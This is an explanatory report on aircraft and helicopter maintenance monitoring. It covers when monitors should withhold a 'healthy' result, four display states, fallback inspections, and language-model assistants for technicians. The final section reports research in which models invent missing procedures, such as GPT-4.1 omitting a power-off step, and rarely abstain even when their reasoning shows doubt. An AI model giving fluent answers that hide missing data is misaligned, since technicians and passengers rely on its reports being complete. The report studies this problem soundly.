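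The apparent size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure it. When models trained on FD001 were tested on FD003, where the engines develop a fault the model has never seen, the 2025 benchmark reported an error of 51.49 flights without adaptation. Lawal and colleagues found that the typical error grew only 1.4-fold in the same test. Part of the difference probably comes from the test data. The benchmark made one prediction per engine, while Lawal and colleagues sampled from every flight in each engine's life. Roughly half of those flights have the capped value of 125, which is easy to predict.

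Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, used airline service data to train a model on two compressors from the left side of one aircraft and test it on three others. The compressors supply air to the cabin and other systems. The original model represented time in service on a fixed scale suited to the lifetimes of the two training compressors, about 6,300 and 6,900 hours. The adapted model estimated a separate time scale for each compressor from its early wear.

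| Test compressor | Actual life | Average error, fixed scale | Average error, adapted scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 hours | 128 hours | 245 hours |
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 hours | 1,530 hours | 1,222 hours |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 hours | 1,952 hours | 1,149 hours |

The fixed scale worked very well when the new compressor lasted about as long as the training units, but badly when it lasted much longer. Using the adapted scale with a second type of model reduced the largest error further, to 761 hours. The researchers then tested each of 18 compressors after training on the other 17. Adaptation and the second model together cut the average error from 1,276 to 412 hours, but three compressors still had errors of 877 to 1,283 hours.

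These figures are probably better than an airline would get. The models predict the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours using each compressor's actual total life, which nobody knows while the compressor is still in service. For one test unit, the early estimate of total life was 21 percent too high. The histories also ended in planned removals, so "remaining life" partly reflects when somebody chose to remove the unit.

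The second model gave 95 percent intervals that contained the true value 93 to 97 percent of the time on the three test compressors. This is encouraging, but three compressors provide only three independent cases. The three compressors with large errors in the 18-unit test all had unclear early wear trends, which is the most useful finding for deciding when to withhold a prediction. Zhang and colleagues propose using the first 20 percent of each unit's data to flag such compressors, then waiting for more data before making a maintenance decision. They found this pattern in those same 18 compressors, so the flag still needs to be tested on new ones.

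### When to withhold a "healthy" result

A bound on remaining life helps with planning, but an engineer also has to decide whether to inspect an engine now. Under the same cost rule used for inspections, the system should withhold the "healthy" result and recommend an inspection when the probability of a fault, *p*, exceeds *c* / *L*, the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a missed fault. If an inspection costs $2,000 and a missed fault costs $500,000 (illustrative figures), the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.4 percent. An engine that is 99.5 percent likely to be healthy should still be inspected, because its 0.5 percent chance of a fault exceeds that threshold.

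Missing data can move an engine across this threshold without changing anything on the screen. Suppose 1 percent of similar engines have the fault and the model normally detects 80 percent of those. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of a fault when there is no alert is

> 0.01 × 0.20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2 percent,

and the "healthy" result is justified. If a sensor drops out and the model can now detect only half of the faults, the probability becomes 0.5 percent. The system still gives no alert, but it should no longer report a healthy engine.

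Outside the ODD, nobody knows how many faults the model detects, so nobody can calculate *p* this way. Inspections can provide direct evidence, but an airline needs roughly 750 clean ones in comparable conditions before it can be reasonably sure that *p* is below the threshold. If the true probability were 0.4 percent, inspectors would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no fault in 750 engines. Without that evidence, the model should not rate an unfamiliar engine "healthy" by default.

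Money alone is a poor basis for a safety requirement. If the price of an inspection rises from $2,000 to $20,000, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 4 percent, although the fault is no less dangerous. An airline could also raise the threshold by choosing a lower value for *L*, even though passengers and crew bear much of the risk. For faults that can injure people, *L* would have to include a price for lives, and a small change in that price could decide whether the aircraft is inspected.

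A safer rule sets a maximum acceptable probability first, according to how serious the failure would be, and allows cost to justify only additional inspections:

> inspect when *p* > the smaller of *c* / *L* and the safety limit.

With a safety limit of 0.1 percent, the threshold in the example would be 0.1 percent, whatever the inspection costs. Christensen and colleagues suggest similar limits for the edge of the ODD that depend on the severity of a failure. They take the idea from aviation's development assurance levels, which require more rigorous development for functions whose failure would be more serious. Those levels do not provide a number for these limits, so developers have to choose one and document it.

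### Coverage, error and systems that rarely answer

Coverage here means the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the answers, because the system withholds the doubtful ones. Consider 1,000 engines that a model would report as healthy, four of which have a fault. The system withholds results for the least certain engines first, and mechanics inspect those engines and find any fault. Using the costs from the previous example:

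| Coverage | Inspections | Missed faults | Errors among answers | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 0.40% | $2.0 million |
| 90% | 100 | 2 | 0.22% | $1.2 million |
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0.20% | $1.5 million |
| 10% | 900 | 0 | 0% | $1.8 million |

The first 100 inspections find two faults, a rate of 2 percent, so they are well worth the money. The next 400 find only one, a rate of 0.25 percent, which is below the 0.4 percent threshold. On cost alone, the airline should stop at 90 percent coverage, but a safety limit of 0.1 percent would require the extra 400 inspections.

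A fair objection to abstention is that a system may look safe by rarely answering. In the bottom row it makes no errors, but mechanics have to inspect 900 of the 1,000 engines, so the airline gains little over its old inspection schedule. The one method in the tests by Lawal and colleagues that could abstain did so in 85 percent of cases in the hardest new conditions. They consider this appropriate where the training data contains no information about the new conditions, but warn that "abstention transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty". A system that rarely answers may still be unreliable when it does. On concrete older than any in the training data, that method answered only 3 percent of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 67 percent of those.

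A developer who reports an error rate should also report coverage, the share of cases in which the system makes a prediction. Coverage should be given both overall and for the conditions that matter most, such as hot airports or engines close to removal, because an average can hide the fact that a system makes predictions for nearly every new engine but almost no worn ones. It also helps to count how many real faults were among the withheld cases. If 9 out of 10 were, the model found at most one in ten, and the safety of the engines with withheld predictions depends on what the airline does when it gets no prediction.

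## What the system should do when its output cannot be used

When a system withholds a prediction, the aircraft usually still has to fly the next morning. Someone needs to know that the prediction is missing, and the airline needs another way to check the aircraft before a hidden fault gets worse.

### Why a silent monitor is unsafe

Engineers use three terms for how equipment behaves after a failure. A fail-safe system moves to a state that does no harm, like a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. A fail-silent system stops producing output so that it cannot give a wrong result. A fail-operational system keeps working, usually because a duplicate takes over. Some automatic landing systems, for example, can complete a landing after one of their channels fails.

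Fail-silent design works well in the A330's flight controls. When a computer stops performing a function because its two channels disagree, another computer takes over. Silence is safe there because the rest of the system treats a silent computer as failed.

A maintenance monitor that only sends alerts is silent both when it fails and after every healthy flight, so a crashed server looks the same as a healthy fleet. Fail-silent design, which protects an aircraft in flight, therefore gives false reassurance when used in a ground-based monitor.

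The remedy is to send a positive report after every flight, including the uneventful ones, and to have separate software check that the reports arrive:

1. The checking software takes the list of completed flights from the airline's flight records.
2. It looks for a report on each flight that lists the valid inputs and the completed checks.
3. If the report is missing or lists too few valid inputs, it changes the display to "not assessed".

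This software has to run separately from the monitor, because a crashed program cannot report its own crash. It also has to check that data is arriving, not only that the monitor is running, because a server can run normally while receiving no data. The FAA wants airlines to identify any loss of data as soon as possible, through an automated alert or a trained technician. For hundreds of aircraft, an automated alert is better, because people are poor at noticing missing data.

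A second route for the data can make its collection fail-operational. If the radio link loses a snapshot, the airline can still download the recording after landing. The FAA accepts the use of data stored on board to fill gaps. A second route doesn't help if the sensor itself has failed.

### "No fault found" and "not assessed"

"No fault found" is the result of a completed check for particular faults on a particular flight, and the display should name the faults and the flight. "Not assessed" means there was no valid check, so the aircraft's condition is unknown.

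Helicopters give a rough idea of how much the difference matters. Many carry a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which records vibration and other data from the rotors and gearboxes. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the vibration part of these systems, *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (CAP 753, 2018), cites a review from the mid-1990s in which the systems detected about 70 percent of the failure modes they were designed to monitor.

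Suppose that 1 percent of 1,000 helicopters have a fault, that valid data arrives from 900 of them, and that the system has a 70 percent chance of detecting any given fault. (The CAA's figure refers to types of failure, so this is only an approximation.) Among the 900, the system finds 6.3 of the 9 faults on average and misses 2.7. If we ignore false alarms, a helicopter with "no fault found" has a 0.3 percent chance of a fault. Each of the other 100 has a 1 percent chance, more than three times as high. Those 100 contain more than a quarter of the undetected faults, but if the screen shows both groups in green, users cannot tell which helicopters these are. Their risk is higher still if faults can cause the loss of data.

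### Four states for a maintenance monitor

A monitor can show this difference with four defined states. In the table, maintenance control is the airline desk that coordinates repairs, and the allowance is the number of flights for which the airline tolerates a gap.

| State | Entry condition | Display | Forbidden advice | Who acts, and by when | Return to normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
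| Normal | All required inputs are valid, the aircraft is within the ODD and the latest self-test passed | "No fault found" or an alert, with the flight and the faults it covers | Any claim about faults the model cannot detect | An engineer reviews alerts at the usual times | Not applicable |
| Degraded | An input is missing, but tests have shown how well the model works without it; or a gap is within a short allowance | The remaining outputs, the missing input and the flights left before "not assessed" | Longer inspection intervals; closing an open alert | Maintenance control arranges a repair before the allowance runs out | Valid readings from the repaired source |
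| Not assessed | A required input is missing beyond the short allowance, the aircraft is outside the ODD, or the model cannot rule out a fault with enough confidence | A grey field with the last assessed flight, the fallback task and its deadline; old values only in the history | Any "healthy" result, forecast of remaining life or delay to an inspection | Maintenance control orders the fallback task, and a technician completes it by the deadline | Valid data and an engineer's review of what changed during the gap |
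| Failed | A self-test fails, reports stop for many aircraft, or engineers find an error in the software | A warning from separate software on every affected aircraft | All advice, including advice since the last successful self-test | The monitoring team acts at once; maintenance control plans the scheduled tasks the same day | The team finds the cause, repeats the tests and reprocesses every flight since the last successful one |

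The system reports "not assessed" for one aircraft or engine, and may do so even when the software is working as intended. "Failed" means the monitor itself is not working, which can affect the whole fleet.

The degraded state is the easiest to misuse because the airline still gets some outputs and has little reason to hurry the repair, so a temporary arrangement can last for months. Developers also need to test the model separately for each combination of missing inputs. If they have never tested it without fuel flow data, the system should switch directly to "not assessed" when that data is lost.

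An alert can be based on less data than a "healthy" result, because partial data can reveal a fault even when it cannot rule one out. The CAA wants systems to process partial data sets and let them trigger alerts. A maintenance monitor should do the same in both the degraded and "not assessed" states.

### Returning to the scheduled task

The natural fallback is the inspection that the monitoring replaced. For most large aircraft, that inspection comes from MSG-3, a method named after the Maintenance Steering Group. Working groups of manufacturers and airlines identify how each system can fail. At the first level of analysis, they sort each failure by whether the crew would notice it and whether it affects safety, operations or only cost. At the second, they choose a task that would find or prevent the failure, or decide that no task is worthwhile. Regulators approve the resulting list of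 tasks, and each airline bases its own maintenance programme on it.

In April 2018 the regulators' policy board for this process, the IMRBPB, published Issue Paper 180, which adds an optional third level. At this level, the working group can ask whether health monitoring could replace the scheduled task, which the industry calls the classic task. *From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management* (2023), a white paper from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists three possible results: monitoring can replace the classic task completely, replace part of it in a "hybrid" arrangement, or leave it unchanged.

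The idea dates back to at least 1997, when EASA's *IMRBPB issue papers* lists a paper on engine trend monitoring as an alternative to on-condition maintenance. But the regulators have kept the new option narrow. IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) repeats that monitoring can replace only non-safety tasks. It cannot replace tasks that cover candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are checks that the aircraft's safety case may depend on.

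In *Maintenance of Tomorrow*, Weiss (2018), Airbus' head of maintenance programmes for aircraft systems, describes a system that fills fuel tanks with nitrogen-rich air to prevent explosions. Its air separation modules gradually let through more oxygen. The traditional maintenance task is to replace each module at a fixed interval, whatever its condition. With monitoring, the aircraft sends the oxygen concentration to the ground on each flight. An alert at 6 percent gives the airline time to plan a replacement before the concentration reaches 9 percent, when the aircraft produces a message that affects its departure.

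Suppose a module is at 5.9 percent when the data stops, and the concentration rises by 0.01 percentage points per flight (an illustrative rate). The 6 percent alert is due after 10 flights but never comes. After 310 flights the concentration reaches 9 percent, and the aircraft's own message appears with no time left to plan. If that message relies on the same broken sensor, it does not appear either. The airline has cancelled the fixed replacement date, so nothing else would prompt it to change the module.

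Airlines will usually have a classic scheduled task to return to. Weiss describes the monitoring as an alternative that each airline may choose, and Meissner and colleagues explain that airlines must be able to opt out, which requires a fallback such as the classic task. It is harder to decide when that task falls due if, for example, the classic inspection interval is 1,000 flights and the data stops 2,600 flights after the last hands-on inspection.

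- Counting from the last hands-on inspection makes the task 1,600 flights overdue, so the aircraft cannot fly until someone does it.
- Counting from the last valid monitoring result gives the airline another 1,000 flights. This is reasonable only if the monitor can find the same faults at least as early as the inspection can.
- A separate allowance for gaps can be based on how fast the fault grows.

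The last option makes the most sense for a short outage:

> longest gap ≤ shortest time from first detectable sign to failure − time needed to inspect and repair

This formula uses the shortest time because a fault could become detectable just after the last valid reading. For a hybrid task, the manual part stays on its normal schedule.

The FAA expects the holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer, to consider allowable interruptions and procedures for missing information during certification. Boeing proposed making the airline responsible for other ways to collect data when transmission fails. The IMRBPB recorded this proposal but considered it too detailed for the issue paper. Neither the FAA's expectation nor Boeing's proposal sets a common time limit for gaps in the data.

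Regulators also disagree about what kind of task monitoring is. In the meeting notes of the IMRBPB (2025), Marwan Khub of the United Arab Emirates' regulator suggests treating it as a scheduled task with a continuous interval. Raffaele Iovinella of EASA, who chaired the meeting, doubts that it fits the existing categories and calls it "a new animal". Khub's suggestion is useful for handling data gaps because a flight without valid data would be a missed task, and airlines already have procedures for missed tasks.

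### How long a helicopter may fly without valid data

CAP 753 gives a limit through the minimum equipment list, which sets out what equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and for how long. The CAA wants this list to allow at most 25 hours without a successful download and assessment of any primary indicator, meaning a vibration measure that can trigger an alert. The limit is typically 10 hours for an indicator that engineers are monitoring closely because it has crossed a threshold or shown another worrying sign. The operator has to both download and assess the data to meet either limit.

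The CAA's *Vibration Health Monitoring* (2007) allows the same 25 hours for a failed sensor or system, but only 10 hours if the part was already under investigation for an adverse trend. It allows 100 hours for diagnostics used to balance the rotors. If vibration readings from an airframe-mounted balancing sensor are missing, however, the limit is 25 hours, because the CAA considers those readings vital for monitoring the rotor's condition. These are maximums, and the CAA still expects operators to repair defects quickly.

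The CAA's limit covers the onboard equipment and any necessary parts of the ground station and data transfer. The FAA leaves ground systems out of the minimum equipment list and relies on the airline's procedures for missing data. The CAA's approach is easier to defend, because a failed server leaves the engineer as uninformed as a failed sensor does. The CAA also wants the aircraft or the download device to store data for at least as long as the permitted gap, so that a ground station failure delays the assessment without losing the data.

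Twenty-five hours is too long for some faults. CAP 753 warns that some fatigue failures may be detectable only a few hours before they happen. Suppose a fault gives three hours' warning and is equally likely to become detectable at any moment in a 25-hour gap. If it becomes detectable in the first 22 hours, the part fails before the gap ends, so the chance of this is 88 percent. With a 10-hour limit, the chance is still 70 percent.

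The limit therefore works mainly by reducing exposure. If such a fault appears once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it appears during a 25-hour gap is 1 in 4,000. The chance is much higher after an adverse trend, which is a good reason for the shorter limit. An airline that uses the 25-hour figure for a different component would need to check how often that component's faults appear and how quickly they grow.

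### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers have a well-known pattern for using software that is too complex to verify fully. The standards body ASTM International covers it in its standard F3269 under the name run-time assurance:

1. A complex function, such as a neural network that steers a drone, does the normal work.
2. A simple monitor, which engineers can verify thoroughly, checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe region.
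3. If it is, a switch disconnects the complex function and gives control to a simpler, trusted one.

Some F-16 fighters have a similar automatic system to keep them from hitting the ground, with the pilot in place of the complex function. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It can do this without determining why the pilot is flying towards the ground.

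In a maintenance system, the machine-learning model would be the complex function, the checks on inputs would be the monitor, and the scheduled task would be the trusted alternative. The monitor could also use a few lines of ordinary code to limit how many flights an engine makes without a valid reading. The model may forecast 600 flights for the illustrative engine, but a fast-growing fault could use up the engine's margin in 60, so the limit would have to be below 60 regardless of the forecast or its confidence level.

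Maintenance differs from flight control because no simple monitor can measure whether an engine has a hidden leak, whereas an aircraft can measure its height above the ground. The monitor can check that the inputs are valid and familiar, but not that "no fault found" is correct, so a model that misses a fault in good data will not trigger the switch. Run-time assurance therefore protects against missing and unusual data much better than against ordinary missed faults.

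Maintenance advice also lasts longer than a flight-control command, which is replaced within a fraction of a second. A recommendation to delay an inspection by 500 flights stays in the maintenance plan after the software that produced it has failed. The switch therefore has to withdraw earlier advice too, which is possible only if the airline records which output led to which decision.

The trusted alternative may also be unavailable. Each F-16 that has the system can pull up by itself, but the aircraft in an airline's fleet share technicians and hangars. Suppose a server failure leaves 120 engines unassessed and the airline can inspect six a day. If each aircraft makes 40 flights a week, and an engine can go at most 40 flights without being assessed, technicians can inspect only 42 engines in time, and the other 78 will exceed the limit. An airline has to plan for this, for example by keeping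 a second server and by inspecting the engines with the smallest margins first.

However, the slower pace gives the airline time to recover stored data or repeat a calculation before anyone opens an engine. For vibration monitoring, the CAA already asks for an independent check on commercial ground equipment, such as physical inspections or a second set of equipment with a different processor and software. Operators can stop this check once they have established the integrity of the data and the regulator agrees. A run-time monitor would always have to stay on, because inputs can go missing at any time.

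### The illustrative engine through a 40-flight gap

In the same gap as before, the illustrative engine starts with 18 °C of EGT margin, and a hidden fault raises the margin loss from 0.03 to 0.3 °C per flight. If the unit that collects engine data has lost its temperature input, neither the snapshots nor the recordings contain EGT, although the cockpit gauge still works.

The airline wants 20 flights in hand to arrange an engine removal. At 0.3 °C per flight, they would use up 6 °C, so the longest acceptable gap is

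> (18 − 6) ÷ 0.3 = 40 flights.

The system stays in the degraded state for the first five flights. During those flights, an estimate based on normal wear is wrong by at most 5 × 0.27 = 1.35 °C, even if the worst-case fault is present.

| Flights without EGT | True margin | Monitor state | Message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.0 °C | Normal | EGT margin 18 °C on this flight. No fault found. About 600 flights left at the present rate of wear. |
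| 1 | 17.7 °C | Degraded | No EGT from the last flight. Last valid margin 18 °C, one flight ago. Download the recording. Status changes to "not assessed" after 5 flights. |
| 6 | 16.2 °C | Not assessed | EGT margin not assessed for 6 flights. Recording also has no EGT: check the data unit. Forecast withdrawn. Repair the unit or measure the margin by flight 40. |
| 20 | 12.0 °C | Not assessed | EGT margin not assessed for 20 flights. With a fast-growing fault it could be 12 °C. No repair booked. Maintenance control: book one today. |
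| 40 | 6.0 °C | Not assessed | Limit reached. The maintenance programme requires a valid margin before the next flight. |
| 40, first reading after repair | 6.0 °C | Not assessed | Margin 6 °C, about 11 °C lower than expected. Keep this reading. Repeat the measurement and check the sensor. |
| 40, after four readings | 6.0 °C | Normal | ALERT: four readings average 6 °C. Possible rapid loss of margin, with 20 flights or fewer left. Cause unknown. Inspect the engine before the next flight. |

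In the last message, the monitor is back to normal but the engine is not, which is why the monitor's state and the engine's condition need separate fields. The technicians take the four readings during engine runs on the ground. If single readings scatter by 4 °C, the average of four scatters by 2 °C, so a shortfall of 11 °C is very unlikely to be due to chance. The technicians check the sensor first because bad calibration would affect all four readings.

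The airline could have found the fault earlier by having pilots write down the EGT from the cockpit gauge at take-off, along with the conditions needed to calculate a margin. By flight 20 the engine's margin was 5.4 °C below its normal trend, and the average of a few handwritten readings would probably have shown this while about 40 flights remained.

The 40-flight limit depends on the assumed rate of 0.3 °C per flight. At 0.5 °C per flight, the margin would be gone after 36 flights, before the deadline. A sudden loss of 30 °C, as in some LEAP-1A engines, would exceed the whole margin on any flight in the gap. A 25-hour limit like the CAA's would be stricter, allowing 16 flights if each lasts an hour and a half. This engine would then still have 13.2 °C of margin, or 44 more flights at the assumed rate. The stricter limit would protect better against faster faults, but the airline would have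 to interrupt its schedule sooner.

### Does the fallback cancel the savings?

Airlines want monitoring because scheduled inspections cost a lot and rarely find anything. IATA reports that more than 70 percent of scheduled fault-finding tasks at an average airline have no findings, and Weiss puts the figure for aircraft systems at about 90 percent. IATA cites an estimate that predictive maintenance could save airlines around $3 billion a year. If a technician has to inspect the aircraft every time data is missing, an airline could pay for both the monitoring and the inspections.

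Whether that happens depends mostly on how often the system falls back. Let *C* be the cost of the scheduled inspection, *m* the cost of monitoring over the same interval, *f* the share of intervals that end in a fallback inspection, and *k* the cost of that inspection relative to a scheduled one. Then

> saving per interval = *C* − *m* − *f* × *k* × *C*.

Suppose a scheduled inspection costs $2,000, monitoring costs $200 per interval, and a fallback inspection costs three times as much as a scheduled one because it comes at short notice. If 5 percent of intervals need a fallback, the airline saves an average of $1,500 per interval. The saving disappears if 30 percent need one. IATA puts the cost of delays at $10,000 or more per hour. At $10,000 per hour, if one fallback in ten also delays a flight by two hours, the saving disappears at 22.5 percent.

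A system that falls back in a quarter of intervals is therefore a poor replacement for the inspection. Relaxing the fallback criteria would lower that share without making the data more reliable. It would be better to fix the sensors and data links, or to keep the scheduled task and use the monitoring as an extra. Allowing several days for the inspection also helps, because technicians can often do it during an overnight stop the airline has already planned.

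Strict limits and useful monitoring can coexist, as they have on North Sea helicopters. Operators there voluntarily adopted vibration monitoring in the early 1990s, and the CAA believes this monitoring played a major role in a significant fall in accidents due to rotor, drive-system and engine failures. This supports the safety case more than the financial one, because CAP 753 deals mainly with monitoring that adds to normal maintenance and provides little information on what an airline saves when monitoring replaces an inspection.

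There was still little direct evidence from airliners in 2025. Boeing told the IMRBPB that regulators had approved maintenance reports that included health monitoring, but that it was too early to assess how well the monitoring worked. Airbus expected its first applications by the end of that year. Before dropping any inspections, an airline can estimate *f* by running the monitoring alongside them for a year and counting how often it would have had to fall back on the inspections.

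The more serious difficulty comes later, if the monitoring works well. Technicians who no longer do the classic task lose practice at it, and the airline may give up the tools and hangar time the task needs. The airline may then be unable to carry out the fallback that its manual still lists. One answer is to keep inspecting a small share of the fleet by hand, say 5 percent. This reduces the saving, but it keeps technicians in practice and is one of the few ways to find out which faults the monitor has been missing.

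## Language-model assistants that give maintenance advice

After a monitor raises an alert or reports "not assessed", a technician has to find the right task in a manual. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which technicians spent 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for information. In one example, work on a single brake-system connector on an A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Several companies now sell assistants that answer technicians' questions in ordinary sentences. These assistants use a language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on large amounts of it.

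### From question to answer

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a language model draw on documents that were not in its training data:

1. Software splits the manuals into pages or short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A technician types a question, and the software converts it in the same way.
3. The software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, often the best five.
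4. It may add maintenance records and a written summary of recent sensor data.
5. The language model receives all this material with the question and writes an answer.

Any of these inputs can have gaps. Similarity search is poor at telling aircraft configurations apart, because two pages that differ only in the engine variant and one number score as nearly identical. For the same reason, it can easily return a superseded page instead of the current one.

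*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a troubleshooting passage for an autothrottle that will not arm. The autothrottle needs the outside air temperature. With one type of temperature probe, the system enters the value automatically, but with the other type, someone has to enter it by hand. If the software splits the passage between the instructions for the two probes, the assistant may retrieve only the instruction for the wrong probe.

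A search of maintenance records for earlier valve replacements may find nothing either because nobody has replaced the valve or because the workshop has not filed its report. The assistant may write "this valve has not been replaced" in both cases.

Sensor data has to be converted to text before most language models can use it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues describe a system, FD-LLM, that either writes out the vibration readings or calculates statistics from them. Statistics can hide missing data. Suppose the illustrative engine sends readings for five flights and then none for 40. A summary of all 45 flights could read "average EGT margin 18 °C, no exceedances recorded". Both statements are correct, but the margin may since have fallen to 6 °C. A table of the same flights would show the gap as 40 empty cells.

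### Why fluent text hides a gap

When a numerical model with a fixed set of outputs abstains, it leaves an empty field, but a paragraph can omit information without leaving a visible gap. For example, a five-step procedure without its first step looks like a complete four-step procedure. Technicians can notice the omission only if they already know what the paragraph should contain, in which case they have less need to ask.

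An assistant may have internal evidence that data is missing without reporting it to the technician. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, internally recognize whether the problem is solvable but often don't indicate this in their answers.

### A limit for the wrong engine

In an illustrative case, an engine reaches an exhaust temperature of 940 °C during a ground run, and a technician asks an assistant whether that is within limits. The engine is a variant B, which has a limit of 930 °C. The assistant's library contains only the manual for variant A, which has a limit of 950 °C.

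| | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | 950 °C | No limit found for variant B |
| Applies to | Not stated | This engine is variant B; the only manual found covers variant A |
| Source | "The engine manual" | Variant A manual, revision 41: not applicable |
| Result | 940 °C is within limits | Not assessed |
| Next step | None | Find the limit in the current variant B manual. If it is unavailable, call maintenance control before the next flight |

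The unsafe answer reports that the engine is 10 °C below its limit when it is 10 °C above. The 950 °C figure comes from a genuine, current manual, so a check for invented numbers would not catch the mistake. The safe answer leaves out this figure because a technician in a hurry might use it if no better one is available.

### What companies say about their products

On 20 October, Boeing (2026) announced Dataliner, which it describes as an AI-powered data intelligence platform for airlines. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026), Boeing developed it with Microsoft to combine technical and operational data across a fleet, improve maintenance planning and identify emerging risks. Dataliner will also support existing Boeing products, including Airplane Health Management and Maintenance Performance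 Toolbox. These are Boeing's stated aims, and they aren't backed by measured results in the article. The article describes a data platform rather than a chat assistant and doesn't cover how the platform handles missing data.

Dataliner could reduce some gaps by bringing scattered records together. Aviation Week's *Boeing Sees Engine OEM Role In Dataliner Platform* reports that Boeing is exploring whether engine makers could join, which would combine aircraft and engine data. But a larger collection contains more pages for other variants, so the search has more chances to return the wrong page.

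Other companies advertise chat assistants. According to Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Veryon AIRE Redefines Aviation Maintenance with AI-Powered Intelligence Across the Entire Fleet*, Veryon's product answers questions about a job's work instructions and identifies the exact parts required. HCLTech's *Gen AI for analysis of aircraft maintenance documents* describes an assistant that lists the service bulletins for the A320. Such a list is useful for a search, but a bulletin may apply only to A320s with certain serial numbers or modifications.

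Experiments have found that systems similar to VSight's can invent an answer when the connected documents do not support one, although VSight's *What is retrieval augmented generation* states that in this case "the system does not invent one".

### Experiments on aviation manuals

Ha and colleagues built an assistant for the Cessna 172, a small aircraft with a 961-page maintenance manual. They used a language model to write 400 test questions, which four maintenance specialists checked. The right page was the first result 69 percent of the time and among the first five 93 percent of the time. For questions about diagrams, it was among the first five only 84 percent of the time.

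In one of the misses, the assistant was asked how to remove a radio antenna and retrieved a drawing of the antenna but not the procedure on the page before it. The language model, GPT-4.1, then invented a procedure based on the drawing. It left out the manual's first step, setting the master switch to off, and told the technician to disconnect the cable first, which the manual leaves until last. The answer cited real figures in the manual and gave no sign that the procedure was missing.

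The researchers also scored 100 answers by how closely their meaning matched the correct answer, and the average score was 87 percent. This does not mean that 87 percent of the answers were correct. One answer gave the right torque range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, and still scored slightly below average. The same sentence with a wrong number would probably have scored almost as well.

*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) adds tool recommendations to an assistant for a Lycoming piston engine. The assistant gave the correct tools, or correctly gave none, for six of eight questions and an incomplete set for the other two. When asked how to remove a cylinder, it failed to retrieve the page where the procedure continues, but its tool list was still correct because the list came from a fixed table. A correct tool list could make an incomplete procedure look more trustworthy.

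The much larger CAMB benchmark includes 6,974 multiple-choice questions about particular aircraft. The best model answered 68.9 percent of them correctly, scoring 82.5 percent on the A320's mechanical systems but only 54.4 percent on the Hawker 800XP, a less common business jet. The models were instructed to give only the letter of an answer, so they had no way to abstain.

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) reports retrieval accuracy above 90 percent and search times reduced by over 95 percent, in an evaluation that included ten licensed technicians. This is good evidence that assistants save time but weaker evidence about safety, because a page found quickly may not apply to the aircraft.

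The most important question here is how often an assistant would decline to answer when the right manual is missing. The Cessna, Lycoming and CAMB tests can't show this because all their questions had answers in the source material. The Cessna and Lycoming tests also covered only one aircraft and one engine, both far simpler than an airliner. All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier to answer the questions. Newer models would probably answer more questions correctly, but research outside aviation gives less reason to expect them to reliably notice when the source material lacks an answer.

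### Do models decline when they cannot answer?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. A question about a maintenance limit has the same problem if it omits the engine variant.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, and models trained this way sometimes gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning included doubts. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem. The models tested included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so newer tests are a better guide to current products.

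*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, but 300 of the questions were about features that the wiki documented only later. The subject is far from aviation, but the test resembles using an outdated manual. The models correctly said they lacked the answer to 17 percent of these 300 questions without a search and 56 percent with one. When they could request more searches, the figure fell to 46 percent, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed.

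Some of the wrong answers resemble the engine example. One model was asked about copper horse armour, which was newer than the wiki copy. It replied that the item did not exist and gave the value for golden armour instead. An assistant could similarly reject an unfamiliar engine variant and give the limit for an older one. The researchers had not told the models that the game might contain newer items, so warning an assistant that its manual may be out of date might help. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at acknowledging missing information.

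Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ran a test with several current models. They asked 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. The models could always choose to abstain. Results for four of the eight models were:

| Model | Abstained with correct answer available | Abstained with correct answer removed |
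| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

When the correct answer was removed from the options, the eight models abstained only about 5 percentage points more often on average. A model that abstains often is therefore not necessarily good at detecting gaps. The test is somewhat harsh because the models had no documents to consult and may have abstained on some answerable questions for lack of knowledge. No Arctic specialist checked the questions. Even so, when no option was correct, Fable 5.1 chose one about half the time, and 5.6 Sol almost always did.

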